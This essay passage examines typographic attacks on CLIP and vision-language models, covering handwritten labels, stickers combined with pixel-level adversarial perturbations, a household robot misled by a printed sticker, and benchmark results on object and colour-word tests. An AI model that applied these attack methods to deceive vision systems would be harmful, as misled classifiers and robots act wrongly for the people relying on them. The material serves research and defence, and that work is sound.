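Uesaka and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a classifier built from ideal caption scores can do than the best possible classifier. One term in the limit disappears if, for every image, the probability of captions naming a class is proportional to the probability that the class is the right label. They argue that templates such as "a photo of a dog" roughly satisfy this condition, which is reasonable for most photographs. The apple with the note breaks the condition because the note makes captions about iPods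 much more probable while the fruit remains an apple. Even a perfect model of captions can therefore misidentify the object in such an image.

### How often captions repeat the writing

The ratio for the word depends on how people caption pictures with writing in them. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, using LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They ran a text-recognition model over the images and compared the words it found with the words in each caption.

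| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images with visible text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words also visible in the image | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| The same, allowing for misread spellings | 30.5% | 16.8% |

In LAION-2B, about 61% of the images with text have a caption that repeats at least one of the visible words exactly. Lin and colleagues put this above 90% in their introduction, but the counts in their results support the lower figure. LAION's makers used CLIP to filter the collection, discarding image-caption pairs that CLIP scored below 0.28 for similarity. If CLIP favours captions that repeat visible words, the filter will have kept too many of them. CC12M, a smaller collection filtered with rules instead of CLIP, has a lower but still substantial share of such captions. Both collections are only indirect evidence of what the model learned from, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training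 data.

These rates are only the numerator of a likelihood ratio. The denominator is the rate at which a word is visible when the caption doesn't contain it, which must be very low for a product name. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the 15.4% average holds for "iPod". The word then favours the caption "iPod" over "Granny Smith" by 20,000 to 1 if it is visible in about one in 130,000 of the pictures captioned "Granny Smith". With CC12M's 6.2%, it would have to be visible in about one in 320,000. So the invented ratio isn't absurd, but the data don't establish it.

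To measure how far CLIP depends on the repeated words, Lin and colleagues also painted over every visible word that appeared in the caption. The average similarity fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over areas of the same kind taken from other images. At a multiplier of 100, that gap corresponds to a factor of about 32 in the ideal model's ratio. This effect is much smaller than that of the note on the apple, but it is an average over words of every kind, including common ones that are weak evidence. For some pictures the score rose when the text was covered. Their example of distracting text is a bag with "EMILY" on it, but a logo or slogan can be part of what a picture is about.

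To test whether the captions cause the reading, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on different samples of three million image-caption pairs. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 20.4% after training on a random sample, 22.8% on images without text, and 7.1% on images that all contained text. When the images contained text but the captions repeated none of it, accuracy was 19.3%. When every word of the caption was visible in the image, it was 1.2%. So captions that repeat the text in an image lower accuracy much more than the text itself does. A model can match such captions by reading alone, and it learns little about objects from them. The result supports the defenders' account of where CLIP's reading comes from, but it counts against the view that reading made CLIP better at recognising things.

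### Fort's stickers

In March 2021, Fort tested CLIP using only true labels. He used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories such as bird, frog and truck. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly without any training on them. Fort then wrote the ten category names by hand and pasted the right name on every image, and CLIP classified all 10,000 correctly. These included a frog that CLIP had classified as a bird before the image had a "FROG" sticker.

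When labels are always true, following them is the right policy, and the test shows how much CLIP could gain from it. The test can't show that CLIP weighed the sticker against the animal, because a program that only read the stickers would also have scored 100%. False stickers usually changed the answer to the word written on them. If they always did, a classifier that followed the stickers would be more accurate than one that ignored them only when more than 87.37% of the stickers were true. A better classifier would follow a sticker when the picture was unclear and ignore it when the picture plainly showed something else.

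Fort next combined the stickers with the older kind of adversarial attack, which changes the pixels themselves. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score of a chosen wrong answer, adjusts all the pixels to raise that score, and repeats, typically for fewer than 100 steps. The result looks the same to a person. In one series, Fort started with a cat that CLIP classified correctly. A "TRUCK" sticker moved the answer most of the way to truck, slight pixel changes then made it a dog, and another "TRUCK" sticker made it a truck again. As Fort kept alternating the two methods, the answer continued to follow the latest change.

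The order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive shouldn't affect the conclusion, but CLIP sees only the final picture. Each set of pixel changes was tailored to the picture as it then stood, including any sticker, and each new sticker altered that picture. The effect of order therefore doesn't prove that CLIP combines evidence badly, but the size of the pixel changes' effect is a problem for the Bayesian reading. Changes that a person can hardly see should not move a sound estimate from truck to dog, and a correct sticker didn't protect against them, even though it was strong evidence.

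Fort tested where in the picture pixel changes had the most effect. In one example, changes over the whole picture made the model classify a bird with a "DEER" sticker as an automobile with 98% confidence, and changes only outside the sticker did nearly as well, at 96%. Changes of the same size within the sticker often failed. He also altered the pixels of a "DEER" sticker towards "automobile", cut it out and pasted it on new images. The scores for both "deer" and "automobile" rose slightly, but the model still chose the object shown. This is a counterexample to the idea that a written word always overrides the picture. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah thought the experiments didn't support one clear explanation, which seems fair.

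### Four objections

When the apple is in plain view, the label adds almost nothing to the evidence about what the object is, as the invented figure of 0.4% expresses. But the label is still evidence about the caption, because a clear view of the apple doesn't show whether the person who wrote the caption cared about the fruit or about the odd word stuck to it. If a critic objects that the visible apple makes the label redundant, CLIP's defenders can concede this about the object and still keep their argument, as long as they claim only that "iPod" was a good choice of caption.

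Extra copies of a label should add little evidence, because someone who writes a false word once can easily write it seven more times. If one copy of "iPod" is worth 20,000 to 1, treating eight copies as independent would make them worth about 2.6 × 10³⁴ to 1, which is ridiculous. Extra copies can still add some evidence, since a second copy may be legible where the first is not, and a word that covers a picture is more likely to be its subject. Lin and colleagues found that captions more often repeat words that are larger in the image. But the success of OpenAI's eight-copy overlay doesn't by itself show that CLIP weights the copies sensibly. A direct test would compare one, two, four and eight copies, keeping the total area of text fixed in one condition and letting it grow in another.

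The handwriting might also count against the label. Makers of iPods don't identify them with handwritten notes, and few people write the name of a thing on an object that is obviously something else unless they are joking or running an experiment. So the 20,000 to 1 in the worked example is probably much too high for the object question, which makes "iPod" an even worse answer to it. Handwriting weakens the label less on the caption question, because whoever posts a photograph of the joke will probably mention the joke. On a jar or a moving box, though, handwriting is often the best evidence there is, and it was perfectly reliable in Fort's accuracy test, where he had pasted the right name on every image.

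A word can be evidence of what a picture shows even if nobody would use it as a label. "Meow" isn't the name of anything, but if it appears more often in pictures of cats than in other pictures, it is some evidence of a cat. That evidence is weak and unspecific, though. "Meow" should hardly help distinguish a Siamese from any other cat, and a row of dollar signs goes with banks, prices and casinos at least as well as with piggy banks. Such an association might reasonably break a tie, but when the question is about the object, it is hard to see why it should outweigh a clear photograph of something else, as it did in a good share of OpenAI's linear-probe tests.

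### Real information, shortcuts or artefacts

Before CLIP existed, researchers were debating cues that predict the right answer well but that an adversary can easily manipulate to indicate the wrong one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after an adversary makes the most damaging change from a permitted set. Ordinary training rewards anything that raises accuracy, so it does not discourage models from using features that are useful but not robust.

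In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that an existing classifier gave a wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and then relabelled each image with that wrong answer. To a person, the resulting images just looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have learned nothing useful. When the wrong answers were random, it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. When each category always received the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible object would lead to wrong answers on the test, it still scored 43.7%. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real dogs and cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that this sort of vulnerability is a "human phenomenon",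 because people decide which features ought to count. They don't claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that doesn't use such features.

A sticker is clearly visible, so it isn't one of the small changes in that experiment. But if the permitted changes include adding text, writing fits the definition of a cue that is useful but not robust. The comparison gives CLIP's defenders a good precedent for saying that a cue can carry real information even if someone can forge it.

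In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) consider the same facts but focus on failure. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In a toy example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, and when they moved the shapes it did no better than guessing. In a medical case they cite, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan. It based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate, which was also real information, though not about the patient's lungs.

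So a cue can be both informative and a shortcut. Whether it is a shortcut depends on the rule that people intended, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this rule can't be identified from the training data alone. If OpenAI intended only to match captions, reading is part of the task. If a user intends to recognise objects, reading a name written on them is a shortcut, and this is hard to dispute for a linear probe with object labels. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. That is good advice for interpreting Fort's perfect score, and it applies to enthusiasm about CLIP as much as to criticism of it.

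Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph comes from the way the lens handles light. It isn't part of the scene, but it isn't noise either, because it helps to locate the light source. Whether something is an artefact also depends on one's purpose. The director J.J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so for his purposes they were part of the picture.

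The word on the apple is not an artefact of this sort, because the ink is in front of the camera. The high score for "iPod" as the name of the object is a better candidate, since it comes from the way CLIP turns writing and fruit into one set of numbers. Buckner suggests a test: change the cue and see whether the thing it predicts also changes. He recalls a wood in Germany where flickering sunlight gave him migraine auras. The auras reliably indicated where he was, but treating them would have done nothing to the trees. Peeling the note off the apple also does nothing to the fruit, but it would change the captions that people write for the photograph. By this test, the word is more than an artefact when the question is how people would caption the photograph, but no better than the aura when the question is what the object is. Buckner warns that the test may be too strict for some sciences,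 but it suits this case well.

### When someone has planted the text

All the ratios so far depend on how the writing came to be there. In another invented case, suppose the word "iPod" is visible on 2% of iPods and on one in a million other objects. The word then favours iPod by 20,000 to 1. Now suppose pranksters put an "iPod" sticker on one in every thousand other objects. The ratio drops to 0.02/0.001001, or about 20 to 1. If the shapes in a dim picture favour an apple by 100 to 1, the stickers change the best answer from iPod, at 200 to 1, to apple, at 5 to 1. If only objects that were not iPods carried the word, seeing it would rule out an iPod.

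CLIP's reliance on writing can therefore be reasonable for the web pictures it was trained on and unreasonable in a shop where customers can bring their own stickers. OpenAI's apple resembles the shop case, because the researchers wrote the note to see whether it would change the answer. Anyone who knew that should have given the note almost no weight as evidence about the object. CLIP received only the photograph, and its training had already fixed how much weight it gives to writing. Nothing in the zero-shot procedure adjusts that weight when people start using misleading labels.

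A user who knows about the cheating can't correct for it just by making "iPod" less likely in advance. A lower prior divides the odds for "iPod" by the same number in every picture, with or without writing. To undo the 40 to 1 in the AutoGluon rerun, the user would have to divide by more than 40, which would also reject any real iPod that beat "Granny Smith" by only 30 to 1. The user needs to reduce the weight of the writing alone, but the score for "iPod" already combines the writing with the fruit.

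## How people handle a word that contradicts a picture

OpenAI called CLIP's answers "absurd", which implies a comparison with people, who would hardly ever call the apple "an iPod". But misleading words also slow people down, because people read them whether they want to or not.

### The Stroop effect

The classic evidence comes from *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935). Stroop asked 100 students to name the ink colours of squares and of colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. They had to name the colours aloud as quickly as they could and correct their mistakes. On average, they took 63.3 seconds for 100 squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 words, which is 74% longer, or nearly half a second more per colour.

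The students still almost always gave the right answers. On the words, 59% of them left errors uncorrected, averaging 2.6 each in 200 answers. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, compared with about 0.2% for the squares. The counts exclude errors that students noticed and corrected, so their first attempts were somewhat less accurate.

The words slowed colour naming far more than the colours slowed reading. When Stroop asked 70 other students to read the words and ignore the ink, the conflicting colours added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which was not a reliable difference. He attributed the slowing in the colour task to the habit of reading words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of how language affects perception, adds that the effect has been replicated for half a century and depends on having learned to read the script. Practice also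 helps people resist it. In Stroop's third experiment, 32 students named the ink colours of conflicting words on eight days, and their times fell by about a third.

The closest human equivalent of a typographic attack is picture-word interference, in which people name a picture with a word printed over it. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) reports that people are usually fastest when the word is the picture's own name, slower when it is a meaningless string such as XXXXX, slower still when it is an unrelated word, and slowest when it is a word from the same category. For example, "cat" printed on a picture of a dog slows people more than "chair" does. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Bürki and colleagues estimated that a related word slows naming by only roughly 20 milliseconds more than an unrelated one. People typically misname only a few percent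 of the pictures.

People need time to answer correctly when a word contradicts a picture. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in experiments that force an answer at a set moment. In about the first 200 milliseconds, people can't really do the task. Between then and about 400 milliseconds, conflicting information strongly affects their answers, and with more time they mostly overcome it. So a very hurried person might make some of CLIP's errors, but we usually judge whether an answer is absurd by comparing it with the answer of someone who has had time to look.

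### CLIP on the same task

Goh and colleagues showed CLIP colour words written in conflicting colours, used zero-shot classification to identify the colour of the letters, and reported a very high error rate. A person can take longer over a hard item, but CLIP puts every image through the same fixed computation, so any interference has to show up in its scores and answers.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) found that when CLIP was shown colour words on a white background, it named the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the written colour for 81.1%. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 90 images in which the word and the ink colour conflicted. Given ten captions of the form "The text says red", CLIP chose the right word 88 times. Given ten of the form "The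 text is written in red color", it chose the right ink colour only 18 times (20%, compared with 10% for guessing). SigLIP-2, a newer model that also matches images with captions, was right about the ink 5–6% of the time.

Two further results make it less likely that CLIP failed because it is bad at colours or because its captions can't direct it to one aspect of a picture. When Arias and colleagues showed CLIP a coloured shape on a coloured background, it gave the shape's colour 83% of the time for captions about the shape, and the background's colour 81% of the time for captions about the background. (It nearly always failed when the part the caption described was black, white or grey and the other part was coloured.) When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with nonsense such as "GRIV", about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. So CLIP can often name the colour of lettering,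 but it usually fails when the lettering is a readable colour word.

Rewording the captions changed which wrong answer CLIP gave but did little to help it name the ink colour. Arias and colleagues tried five wordings on images in which the word named one colour, the ink was another and the background was a third. With "The text says", CLIP followed the word 85% of the time. With "The word is written in" a given font colour, that fell to 60%, but almost all of the difference went to the background colour. The ink colour never got more than 2.4% of the answers, even with the wording that Goh and colleagues had used, "My favorite word, written in the color". A person unsure which colour to name could ask, or work it out from the instructions.

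### Does it matter what the word means?

If words affected CLIP the way they affect people, "cat" should interfere more with a picture of a dog than "chair" does. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (*Language-biased image classification*, 2022) tested this with 274 pictures from two collections that neuroscientists had used to study object recognition. They put each of 150 words on every picture, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". The words were red with a white border, centred on the picture, and small enough to leave most of the object visible.

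CLIP then classified each image by choosing among captions of the form "a photo of a [label]", with labels from either the 12 broad categories or the 138 specific ones. The researchers counted how often CLIP's answer differed from the one it had given for the same picture without the added word. These figures are not error rates, because CLIP's original answer could be wrong.

| Word on the picture | Answer changed, broad categories | Answer changed, specific categories |
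|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "animal" | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific, such as "dog" | 28.3% | 74.0% |

When the printed word was on the list, CLIP's new answer was nearly always that word. Even when the word wasn't listed, 36–46% of the changed answers still fitted it, such as "animal" for a picture with "dog" written on it, so CLIP was evidently doing more than matching spellings. But some of the changes had little to do with meaning. In a separate test, "animal" changed 58% of the answers, two invented words that resembled it each changed 27–28%, and the string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18%.

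Lemesle and colleagues tested whether related words interfere more by comparing each printed word with the label CLIP had given the picture without it. They measured similarity in meaning with Word2Vec, a model that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They found no evidence that related words interfered more. In all four conditions, the word and the original label were no more alike when CLIP changed its answer than when it didn't. Similarity in spelling made no difference either, and the result for meaning was the same with five other CLIP image encoders.

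CLIP therefore behaves differently from people. Lemesle and colleagues also concluded that its image encoder represents a written word and a picture of the same thing differently. As evidence, they compared the image vectors of 156 of the pictures. Adding a word made all the vectors more alike, but "animal" didn't affect pictures of animals differently from other pictures, and "person" produced much the same pattern as "animal".

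The conclusion is plausible for the vector as a whole, but the experiments on people and the CLIP test measure different things. Experiments on people mostly measure delay, and a related word can delay someone who then gives the right answer. The CLIP test counts only changed answers, so it would miss a word that narrowed the gap between the top two labels without reversing them. Relatedness also can't make much difference when the printed word is on the list, because 93% of the answers change anyway. But an effect of relatedness would have been easier to detect in the conditions with rates of 28% and 41%.

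Another result is more favourable to CLIP. Before the word was added, CLIP was on average less confident about the pictures whose labels later changed than about the others. This was clearest when the printed word was not itself on the list. The arithmetic of likelihood ratios implies that an added word should count for more when the picture is unclear, so to that extent CLIP's behaviour was sensible.

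Lemesle and colleagues also tried captions that made the question clearer. For specific words and specific categories, the rate of changed answers was 74% with the plain caption, 88% with "a text that says" and 66% with "a red word label over a picture of a". The rate fell to 35% when the caption quoted the word actually printed on the picture. That is a large improvement, but the word still changed about a third of the answers even though the caption explicitly described it as a word.

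The claim by Noever and Noever that CLIP tends to "read first, look later" rests on single examples, some of which contradict it. When they misspelled "Granny" as "Grannie" on a picture, the image determined the answer. When they built the letters of "alphabet" out of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web". Teker and colleagues found a similar exception when they tested a generated picture of a green "STOP" sign and CLIP chose the caption about the colour. The phrase also implies an order in time, which none of these tests measured. The experiments with forced responses provide some evidence about timing in people.

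### When people go by the label

In the Stroop task, people have to ignore the word, but in other situations a label conflicts with appearances and going by the label is the better choice. *Categories and Induction in Young Children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) studied this in four-year-olds. In one example, a child saw a tropical fish and a dolphin and heard how each breathes. The child then saw a shark, which looked more like the dolphin but which the experimenter called a fish, and had to decide whether it breathed like the fish or like the dolphin.

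When asked about properties that the pictures didn't show, the children followed the label about two-thirds of the time, and adults did so more consistently. The children relied on the label less when the question was about something that depends more on appearance, such as weight. Gelman and Markman concluded that even young children take a label to show what kind of thing something is, and expect things of the same kind to share hidden properties.

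Sloutsky and Fisher (2004), in *Induction and Categorization in Young Children*, offered a simpler explanation. They proposed that a young child treats a label as one more feature of the animal, alongside its shape and colour, and judges by overall similarity. In their model, the similarity of two animals is

similarity = W^(1 − L) × S^(N − k)

Here N is the number of visual features and k is the number that match. Each mismatch therefore multiplies the similarity by S, a number between 0 and 1. L is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and W, also between 0 and 1, is the penalty for different labels. The child chooses each animal with a probability proportional to its similarity to the new one.

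Suppose S is 0.5, and the shark differs from the dolphin in one visual feature and from the tropical fish in three. Without labels, the shark's similarity is 0.5 to the dolphin and 0.125 to the tropical fish, so the child picks the tropical fish 20% of the time. Now suppose the experimenter calls the shark and the tropical fish "fish", and W is 0.1. The similarity to the dolphin drops to 0.05, and the child picks the tropical fish 71% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a label can outweigh appearances even for someone who has no concept of a kind.

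Gelman and Markman found that children also drew the inference when the two things had different names with the same meaning, such as "rock" and "stone", which is hard to explain if children only match words. Fisher, Matlen and Godwin (2011) later reported that four-year-olds did this only with names that often occur together in speech, such as "bunny" and "rabbit", whereas adults did it with other synonyms too. Sloutsky and Fisher also tested children's memory and found that young children remembered individual pictures well. This suggests that they had been comparing the animals' looks, because someone who reasons from the category "cat" has little need to remember a particular cat. The dispute is mainly about young children, since both sides accept that adults can reason from categories.

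Sloutsky and Fisher's model is close to the way CLIP classifies. Taking logarithms turns the similarity into a weighted sum of mismatches, and the rule for choosing between animals into a softmax. So CLIP could let a word outweigh a picture without grasping what kind of thing the word names. Its answer could still be reasonable, since a child who worked this way would be right about the shark.

However, the children's situation differed from CLIP's in other respects. The experimenter used the word "fish" to describe the animal, the description was true, and nobody had asked the children to disregard it. The note on the apple was only a word in the scene, and it was false as a description of the object.

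### Being influenced and being unable to stop

The human experiments suggest distinguishing between being influenced by a word and being unable to set it aside when asked about something else. The words strongly influenced Stroop's students, as their times show, but nearly all their final answers were about the ink. We can tell the two apart by asking different questions about the same picture. CLIP was right 98% of the time with captions about the text but 20% of the time with captions about the ink, so it mostly couldn't set the word aside.

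CLIP can't reliably tell a user the colour of the ink when the lettering spells another colour, but this failure can't all be blamed on the image encoder. The encoder computes its vector without access to the question, whereas Stroop's students knew the task before they saw the words. The caption "The text is written in red color" also contains the word "red", so it may partly match an image of that word whatever colour the ink is.

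The argument that "iPod" is good evidence explains why the word should have some influence, but not why that influence should persist when the question makes the word irrelevant. A person with time to look differs most from CLIP on such questions.

The Stroop effect does not reflect good judgement in people, so a model's error is not reasonable just because it resembles the effect. On Stroop's sheets, no word appeared in its own colour, and each appeared equally often in the other four. The word "red" therefore ruled out red ink and favoured none of the other colours. A student who had noticed this should have counted the word as evidence against "red", yet the habit of reading still interfered. In the full set of 100 images that Teker and colleagues made, each word appears once in each of the ten colours, so it gives no information about the ink. People and CLIP may both have acquired a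 habit that is useful elsewhere, but it does not help either of them in these tests.

Differences between CLIP and people don't settle the matter either. CLIP's classification of a dog, unlike people's, is disturbed no more by "cat" than by "chair", but that doesn't by itself make CLIP less reasonable. It was sensible for the four-year-olds to go by the word "fish" because adults usually name animals correctly and fish tend to breathe in the same way. Those facts would support the same inference by a machine, even if it worked very differently from a child.

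## Whether models that answer in sentences still follow the label

CLIP could answer "an apple with a note that reads 'iPod'" only if somebody had put that caption on its list. A generative vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's own, to a language model, which also receives the user's question and writes an answer in sentences. The user can therefore ask about the object, and the model can mention both the apple and the note.

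This makes it possible to test the two accounts of the apple. If the error came from the question CLIP had to answer, a clear question about the object should remove it. If the image encoder loses information about the object, or the model gives writing too much weight, some of the error should remain however clear the question is. CLIP's defenders also can't appeal to web captions in the same way here, because developers train these models to answer questions, and a model that names the word when asked about the object has failed at that task.

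### Notes beside objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of photographs for such a test. Nine people used their own smartphones to photograph everyday objects in homes, shops and streets. Beside each object they put a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different object names and 206 words or phrases. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph in which they covered the writing with the colour of the note. The copy still shows the object and the note, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the word.

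*Not What You Asked For* first tested 99 models that work like CLIP, giving each a choice of two labels, the object's name and the written word. Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points on average. The paper at one point gives this as 26%, but the unit is points. The average doesn't include any generative models.

The models' results varied widely. OpenAI's CLIP models were among the worst, and the accuracy of one of the larger ones fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A smaller model from the OpenCLIP project fell only from 98.4% to 91.8%. The training data made a clear difference. Among models of one design, accuracy with the notes was 88.7% after training on unfiltered web data, but 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP had selected the image-caption pairs. That supports the suspicion that LAION's filter favoured captions that repeat visible words. The number of parameters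 (the values that training adjusts) had no noticeable effect, although the Boston team behind the web-artifact attacks had found larger CLIP-type models more vulnerable.

Westerhoff and colleagues then asked twelve generative models "What entity is depicted in the image?" and told them to reply with (a) or (b), where one option was the object and the other was the written word. This is still a forced choice, but the question is plainly about the object and one of the options is correct. The table gives the accuracy of ten of the models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

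| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

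All the models got the same clear question, but GPT-4o was right 97% of the time and the 12B version of Gemma 3 only 52%, little better than guessing. The question therefore can't explain the difference between them.

### One image encoder, several language models

The LLaVA models help separate the encoder's part in the error from the language model's. They all use the image encoder of the OpenAI CLIP model that scored 33.9% as a classifier, but accuracy was 84.9% with the largest language model attached. The encoder must therefore have kept enough information to identify the object in most of the pictures where CLIP had chosen the word. This doesn't quite show that CLIP's final vector contains that information, because LLaVA gives its language model a grid of activations from different parts of the picture instead of that one vector.

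Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. The results show a trend in that direction, but the 13B version of LLaVA did no better than the 7B version, and the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. The LLaVA versions also use language models from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

Training a 7B LLaVA model with an encoder that resists text better did not reduce the effect of the writing. As a classifier, the new encoder had lost only 25 points, compared with 65 for the original OpenAI encoder. On the photographs with visible writing, the new model scored 45.5% and the original scored 54.7%. The new model also scored lower when the writing was covered, so the writing lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount, 44 and 42 points. The researchers tested this with only one small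 language model and didn't tune the training for the new encoder, but the result suggests that how the language model uses the encoder's output matters at least as much as how well the encoder resists text on its own.

### A robot with no forced choice

A system built on CLIP can avoid the forced choice without a language model by rejecting every candidate that scores below a set minimum. The household robot in *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026) works this way. In a simulated home, it has to find an object that the user names and move it to a given place. The researchers started from an existing robot program. They kept its object detector, which they say is not vulnerable to writing, to locate objects, and added CLIP to identify them. The robot treats an object as the requested one if its cosine similarity to the request is above 0.28. Without stickers, the requested objects scored 0.28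 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25.

Without any added sticker, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 test episodes, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. The researchers repeated these 59 episodes with a printed sticker in the room bearing the name of the requested object. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them (67.8%) and delivered it in 7 of those.

In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot wrongly picked up the sticker itself, a piece of paper with a word on it. In the other three, it picked up a knife standing in front of a partly hidden sticker. So the study only occasionally shows CLIP confusing a real object with the requested one. A comparison with blank stickers would have shown more exactly how much the word contributed.

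The result is still awkward for CLIP's defenders, because no list forced CLIP to choose a label and it could have rejected the sticker. The researchers argue that raising the minimum score wouldn't have solved the problem, because the sticker scored in the same range as the real object. But the robot's design was also partly to blame. Once CLIP had identified the sticker as the requested object, the robot stored that label in its map of the home and did not check it again before grasping. The researchers recommend a second check before grasping, and confirming a label from several viewing angles before adding it to the map.

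### Colour words and the wording of the question

Colour-word tests are useful here because the same picture allows a question about the ink and a question about the word. Teker and colleagues showed older open generative models words in conflicting ink and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while LLaVA gave only the ink colour for 54.4% of the pictures. The researchers counted the ink colour as correct, although they had deliberately left the question ambiguous. Someone who sees "RED" in blue ink could reasonably take the question to be about the colour the word names, so some of these errors result from the question's wording.

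They then gave one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, clearer questions. When they used one short sentence to ask for the ink colour and requested a one-word answer, it was right 60.0% of the time. A longer instruction that told it to ignore the written word lowered this to 31.1%. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it, but this is only a guess because the two prompts also differed in other ways. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

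The 97% shows that this model can identify the ink colour in nearly every picture, so its errors with other wordings don't come from missing information. But several of the failed questions were clear enough for a person, and if a user has to try a dozen wordings to find one that works, the model is also at fault.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text?*, kept the same wording but changed where the question appeared. They either typed "What color is the text?" as a prompt or printed it in black inside the picture, above the coloured word. They ran the commercial models in April and May 2026. For the harder colour pairs, the table shows how often some of the models answered with the colour the word named.

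| Model | Question in the picture | Question typed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 78.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 67.0% | 1.0% |

Typing the question instead of printing it in the picture cut the average rate of these errors from about 50% to 9% across the 15 models in the main results, a drop of roughly four-fifths. It removed a little under half of the errors made by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had made fewer to start with. Part of the improvement may come from removing an ambiguity, because a picture with the question printed in it contains two pieces of text, and "the text" could mean either.

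The models' total error is higher than the remaining 9%. Zhao and colleagues used 59 colour names, including "denim" and "bronze", and GPT-5.2 gave the exact name only 7.5% of the time even when they typed the question. They counted an answer of "blue" for denim as wrong, but not as following the word.

Warnings have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues report that a prompt warning of the conflict reduced word-following by up to 91%. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question about objects, and it made almost no difference.

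### Models from the summer of 2026

The newest models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested with labelled objects date from 2025, so their results may not hold for current models. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, but it sets one text against another instead of a text against an object. Each of its 300 pictures contains two phrases, one on top of the other. Thin outlines form the letters of one phrase, and soft shading forms the letters of the other.

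The six models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They transcribed the outlined phrase perfectly in 80% to nearly 100% of the full-size pictures, depending on the model and the prompt. None got the shaded phrase right in more than 1%, even when the prompt explained how the picture worked and told them to ignore the outlines. Ten people read both phrases in 96% of the pictures. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded phrase in 94–100% of them.

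These models could therefore read the shaded phrase, but not when sharper letters were in front of it, and a precise instruction barely helped. This does not imply that they would call a labelled apple an iPod. An apple in plain view is much easier to make out than faint shading behind another word, and models from 2024 already identified most labelled objects correctly.

### How much of the error a better question removes

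Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested whether models do better with labelled objects if they examine the writing before answering. Using a method from the Boston team, they first asked the model to look for suspicious text or logos, then repeated the question along with what it had found. The table compares this method with the plain question, both on the photographs with handwritten notes and on pictures with misleading text that a model wrote to suit each one.

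| Model | Notes: plain question | Notes: inspect first | Composed text: plain question | Composed text: inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 96.6% | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 86.9% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 89.4% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 99.7% | 54.8% | 50.8% |

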